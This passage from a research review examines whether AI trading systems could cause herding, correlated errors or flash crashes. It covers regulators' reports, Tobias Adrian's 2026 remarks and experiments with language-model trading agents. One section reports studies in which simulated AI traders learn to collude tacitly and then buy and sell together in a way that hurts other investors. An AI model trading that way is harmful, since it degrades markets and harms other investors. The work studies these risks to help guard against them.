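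The argument is sound, but the group's main example is weaker. The example is a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025 in which about $19.3 billion of positions were forcibly liquidated. A forced liquidation closes a trader's position when the collateral runs short, and a very simple program can do it. The crash is evidence that forced sales can spread quickly, but not that AI had made the traders' strategies alike.

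The FSB did not present the practices as a complete answer. When it opened the consultation, the FSB (2026) said they were not an international standard and that it had not developed them to address recent risks from frontier AI models. In 2025, it had already encouraged regulators to improve their monitoring of the wider system.

Cyber risk has been the FSB's most prominent AI concern this year. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, emphasized it in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. When it announced the letter, the FSB (2026) also noted his concern about increased leverage in bond and equity markets. That leverage would make simultaneous selling more damaging, whether or not AI had prompted it.

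### Agreement without much independent evidence

| | IMF staff, 2024 | FSB, 2024–2026 | BIS and its economists, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why strategies converge** | Similar training data, open-source AI and common vendors, according to market participants | Copied choices, models that improve with use, few good options, undisclosed training data | Reliance on the same models, data and algorithms |
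| **Markets affected** | Mainly capital markets | Trading, lending, insurance and bank funding | The financial system as a whole |
| **Evidence** | Interviews, fund turnover and market data | Earlier research and a survey of regulators | Mainly economic reasoning |
| **Remedy** | Circuit breakers, margin rules, maps of AI dependencies, reports from large traders | Better monitoring, transparency rules, circuit breakers, voluntary practices for firms | Preparation by central banks and updated regulation |

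The three bodies largely agree about the danger, but they also draw on one another's work. The FSB cites Gensler and Bailey's 2020 paper for the claim that models trained on similar data make correlated predictions. It also cites that paper, a 2023 note by IMF staff and a report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for the danger to markets. It cites Aldasoro and colleagues for the point that generative AI's speed, automation and wide use could amplify these vulnerabilities. In its 2025 report, the FSB used the IMF's count of AI patents as an example of how to track adoption. The BIS (2025) had summarised the FSB's 2024 report that June.

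The BIS hosts the FSB's secretariat in Basel, and the FSB's members include international financial institutions as well as national regulators. The institutions' agreement shows that officials widely share the concern, but because they are so closely connected, it should not count as three separate confirmations.

The IMF staff did the most of the three to look for the effect in market data, but they did not measure how similar firms' trades were. The FSB's survey is also original evidence, but mainly about how little regulators can observe.

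## Adrian's 2026 statements and the experiments that bear on them

Adrian returned to AI twice in the summer of 2026, shortly before he left his post. In June he warned about fast trading in illiquid markets and collusion between AI systems, but did not mention herding. He made the herding argument in July. Researchers have tested parts of that argument by having AI models trade in simulated markets. In a Federal Reserve experiment, the AI traders followed the crowd less often than human professionals did, though the experiment did not test the kind of joint reaction that worries Adrian most.

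### The remarks in Sintra

Adrian spoke on June 30 at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. The first half of his remarks, published as *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), was about AI companies' share prices and debts, and he then turned to trading. Generative AI lets firms write code and test strategies on past data faster, so they can launch a strategy sooner and drop it sooner if it underperforms.

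Adrian worried that the speed and automation of the most liquid markets could spread to less liquid ones. Many assets in the less liquid markets trade over the counter, directly between dealers and investors. An exchange can halt all its trading in a share, but no single operator can halt over-the-counter trading. In 2024 he had described the arrival of quantitative investors in markets such as corporate debt as an improvement, but in Sintra he asked whether the existing safeguards would work in less liquid markets.

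This version of the amplification claim does not depend on the convergence claim, because one large fund selling quickly can move a thinly traded market by itself.

Adrian also discussed agentic trading, meaning trading without human oversight, which had still seemed far off to him in 2024. He said such systems may "promote collusion and increase systemic risk via strategic interactions", and that regulators may struggle to detect it. By May 2026, the US retail broker Robinhood had announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026).

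### The July post on parallel reactions

In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, an IMF blog post of July 23, 2026, Adrian wrote that future flash crashes may arise less from coding errors than from "many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information", which can happen without any system copying another.

Adrian's only evidence was an IMF analysis that he did not name or date. In the full text, which interest.co.nz republished as *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, he wrote that the analysis shows some AI-based funds rebalancing much faster than traditional strategies, "amplifying swings when many models respond to similar signals". He was probably referring to the IMF's 2024 turnover figures for a few small AI-driven ETFs, since they match his description and he mentioned no newer data.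 Turnover figures support his claim that the funds rebalance faster, but not his claim that they amplify swings.

Adrian wanted supervisors to monitor AI-driven strategies more closely and map correlation risks. He also wanted stress tests to capture the speed, scale and interactions of AI-based decisions. He saw better data on firms' market exposures and the models they depend on as a complement to capital and liquidity buffers. For the separate problem of outages, he proposed minimum resilience standards for key providers and contingency plans for failures that hit many firms at once.

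He also warned that regulators could cause convergence by implicitly favoring a small set of approved AI providers or encouraging firms to adopt similar tools. Suppose a supervisor has already assessed three vendors, and a bank that prefers a fourth must carry out a long validation. Each bank has a good reason to choose one of the three, which makes the banking system more uniform. Adrian gave no example of a regulator that has done this, and he acknowledged the benefits of well-assessed suppliers. His own resilience standards could have a similar effect, because large providers can usually meet such requirements more easily than small ones.

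On December 3, at a conference held by the IMF and the People's Bank of China, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva named herding caused by AI agents among the emerging risks to financial stability, according to 葛 (2026), in *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？*. Adrian's concerns in late 2026 were broader. The summary of Jeffery's November interview lists vulnerabilities from AI and tokenization alongside fiscal strains, leverage and geopolitical risks.

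### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An early test of the convergence claim came from the Bank of England. In *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained deep learning models on the same data with subtle differences in settings such as the random seed, an arbitrary number that affects how training begins. The models made similar predictions, but the explanations for those predictions differed. A supervisor who compared two banks' explanations might conclude that their models worked differently, even though their predictions were similar.

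The result supports Gensler and Bailey's argument about shared data, but models that are nearly identical to begin with should agree anyway. Agreement is also harmless when the models are right. A better test would compare the mistakes of models from different developers.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports such a comparison, using 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions and four families of language models. The average correlation between two agents' errors was 0.68 when they ran the same model and 0.40 when they ran different models.

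These correlations determine how many independent opinions a group of agents is worth. If N agents have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten agents running the same model are worth about 1.4, and ten agents running different models about 2.2. So switching vendors helps, but much less than one might expect. It also means that a longer list of approved providers would only partly solve the problem Adrian described.

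The study measured forecasts, however, not trades. Its ten-agent market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent, a difference smaller than the 5.2-point margin of error.

Better models may not solve the problem either. In the market simulation described in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable models behaved in more correlated ways. This correlation improved price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect information, when the models' shared reasoning was accurate, but it became a liability when they shared misinformation. The simulation cannot show how often traders in a real market would all receive the same false information.

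### The Federal Reserve experiment on herding

Many economists define herding more narrowly than Adrian does, as ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether AI agents do this. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino with 32 financial professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

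In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The traders act one at a time, and a market maker usually adjusts the price after each trade. Before learning their signal, traders state what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. A trader who would buy in either case is ignoring the signal, which counts as herding if most earlier trades were purchases.

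In the first version, the market maker knows that the traders have real information, so the price fully reflects earlier trades and traders do best by following their own signals. The AI agents followed their signals in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. The AI agents bought or sold regardless of their signal in 9 percent of decisions, always against the crowd, compared with 19 percent for the professionals.

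In the second version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that any news exists, so it adjusts the price slowly. After a run of purchases, the asset can still be cheap even for a trader with a bad signal, so herding can be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026) reported the results in more detail in June, including those for agents whose instructions stated when herding was the best choice.

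| Second version of the experiment | Human professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed their own signal** | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| **Herded** | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| **Decisions in which herding was the best choice** | 40% | 37% | 82% |

The AI agents' independence came partly from poor reasoning. In one session, four of the first six traders had bought, one had sold, and one had chosen not to trade, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if the earlier trades contained no information. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in both cases.

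Trading firms would have a reason to correct this, because the agents that were told when herding was profitable earned an average of 15 lire, the experiment's fictional currency, compared with 3.8 for those that were not. Hansen and Lee describe the instructed agents as still reluctant to herd, because they missed many profitable chances to do so. But the instructed agents took 58 percent of those chances, compared with about 10 percent for the professionals, who had no such guidance. No real trading firm could give its agents such reliable instructions, since nobody knows in advance when following the crowd will be profitable.

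Hansen and Lee also changed the colors of the signals. When red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. The more advanced Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Every agent that used Claude 3.5 made the same mistake, which is a small example of the danger in a monoculture.

The experiment does not settle whether Adrian is right, because it gives each agent a separate signal. Suppose the asset is worth 0 and eight agents follow their own signals. On average 5.6 sell and 2.4 buy, so most of the trades cancel out. If all eight instead get the same signal from one data supplier, there is a 70 percent chance that all eight sell and a 30 percent chance that all eight buy. This is the parallel reaction that Adrian warned about, although by Hansen and Lee's definition none of the agents is herding, since each follows its own information.

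Hansen and Lee say that they did not study model monoculture. Lee has since taken up the subject with Nagaraj in a theoretical paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). Nagaraj and Lee argue that when many institutions depend on the same agentic systems, a single fault becomes a shock to all of them. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because traders who never imitate one another can still share a faulty tool.

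Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, cited the experiment in a November 2025 speech at Georgetown University, *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability* (Cook, 2025). She said that strategies relying on generative AI may be less prone to herding than human traders, and defined herding in the same narrow way. She also described mixed evidence on correlated trading more generally, drawn from older high-speed algorithms. When these algorithms react simultaneously to a common signal, they can cause excess volatility and mispricing, but in some studies correlated trading improved price discovery without raising volatility.

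### Markets with several language models

Hansen and Lee ran each model separately, so their four models never traded with one another. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested both single-model and mixed markets.

 Prices in both usually stayed close to the asset's fundamental value, with fewer booms and crashes than in comparable experiments with people.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) reports a less reassuring result, which the monoculture argument would not predict. When six agents each used a different language model, bubbles formed in 52 percent of 50 runs. In markets where every agent used the same model, differences between individual agents did not cause wider instability. Agents that share a sensible estimate of an asset's value may keep the price near it, whereas agents that disagree may make it swing. Using different models therefore does not guarantee stability,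 at least in a market with only six traders.

The tendency to herd also varies between models. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave half of their 32 agents a disposition to follow the majority. With Alibaba's Qwen model, those agents switched to the majority's trading style earlier and on weaker evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek, the disposition made no significant difference.

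By contrast, *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents that decide in turn and learn from earlier decisions will eventually all take the same action, whatever their private information. The proof assumes that the agents use earlier decisions correctly, which Hansen and Lee's agents mostly failed to do. A price that adjusts fully to each trade can also remove the reason to follow the crowd, as it did in the first version of their experiment.

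More recent work has moved from simulations to live markets. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) ran agents from four model families and recorded what each one saw before it acted. The agents came to repeat set phrases on their shared message boards. The study recorded wording and trades separately, which matters because agents can repeat the same phrase about a share and still place different orders.

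### Collusion as another route to joint behavior

Adrian raised collusion in Sintra. Traders collude when they coordinate to earn more than they could in competition, which does not require them to interpret the news the same way or copy one another. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji showed that simulated AI traders can learn to collude without any agreement, communication or intent.

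The simulated traders are speculators with private information about an asset. A speculator who trades heavily on it moves the price and reveals the information. As a group they earn more if they all trade lightly, but each can gain by trading more while the others hold back. The speculators use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every action in every situation, and updates it after each trade by blending the new result with the old estimate. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes experiments.

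Goldstein (2026), who also presented at the Sintra forum, described two ways in which these speculators end up colluding. One is a price-trigger strategy, which they learn when the market has little random noise. If a price move reveals that one speculator has traded too aggressively, the others respond by trading aggressively too, which makes it unprofitable to deviate.

When there is a lot of noise, the algorithms collude by mistake. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, and an algorithm gives each new result a weight of one-tenth. One unlucky loss of 30 lowers its estimate for aggressive trading from 10 to 6, so it switches to cautious trading and may never correct the estimate. If all the algorithms learn this way, they can all settle on cautious trading. Goldstein calls this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the first one "artificial intelligence".

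Both make markets less liquid and prices less informative. But speculators who trade less do not cause a joint sell-off, so this work alone does not support Adrian's warning about larger swings.

Newer research by the same economists comes closer to it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* concerns AI speculators that plan ahead by anticipating how their trades will affect later prices. The model also includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited capacity to correct mispricing. The speculators buy aggressively together, which pushes the price up and attracts the positive-feedback investors. The speculators then sell together at the higher price, and the price falls sharply. In trading records this could look much like herding, since several firms buy and later sell at the same time.

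These results depend on the strong assumptions that the market has only a few informed speculators, that they learn in similar ways, and that the trend followers keep following trends despite losing money. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, gives a reason why such losses might continue: AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. By contrast, Goldstein's slides note that initial theoretical work suggests humans may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

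Goldstein argues that experiments with AI carry over to real markets better than experiments with people. That is plausible when trading firms use the same kind of algorithm as the researchers, but a Q-learning program differs greatly from a language model that reads the news. Goldstein acknowledges that limited data makes the question hard to study in real markets.

Cook reported a more basic objection from the economist Laura Veldkamp. Collusion depends on traders using very similar algorithms, but a trader can profit by doing something different when others collude, so firms have a strong incentive to break the pattern. The objection is weaker if firms unknowingly rely on the same underlying models, so a shared supplier could make both collusion and parallel reactions more likely.

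Exchange rules may also slow the spread of agentic trading. Cook noted that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange requires its members to be able to explain and reproduce their algorithms' decisions, which may limit the direct use of generative AI there. The rule does not apply to over-the-counter markets, which were Adrian's main concern in Sintra.
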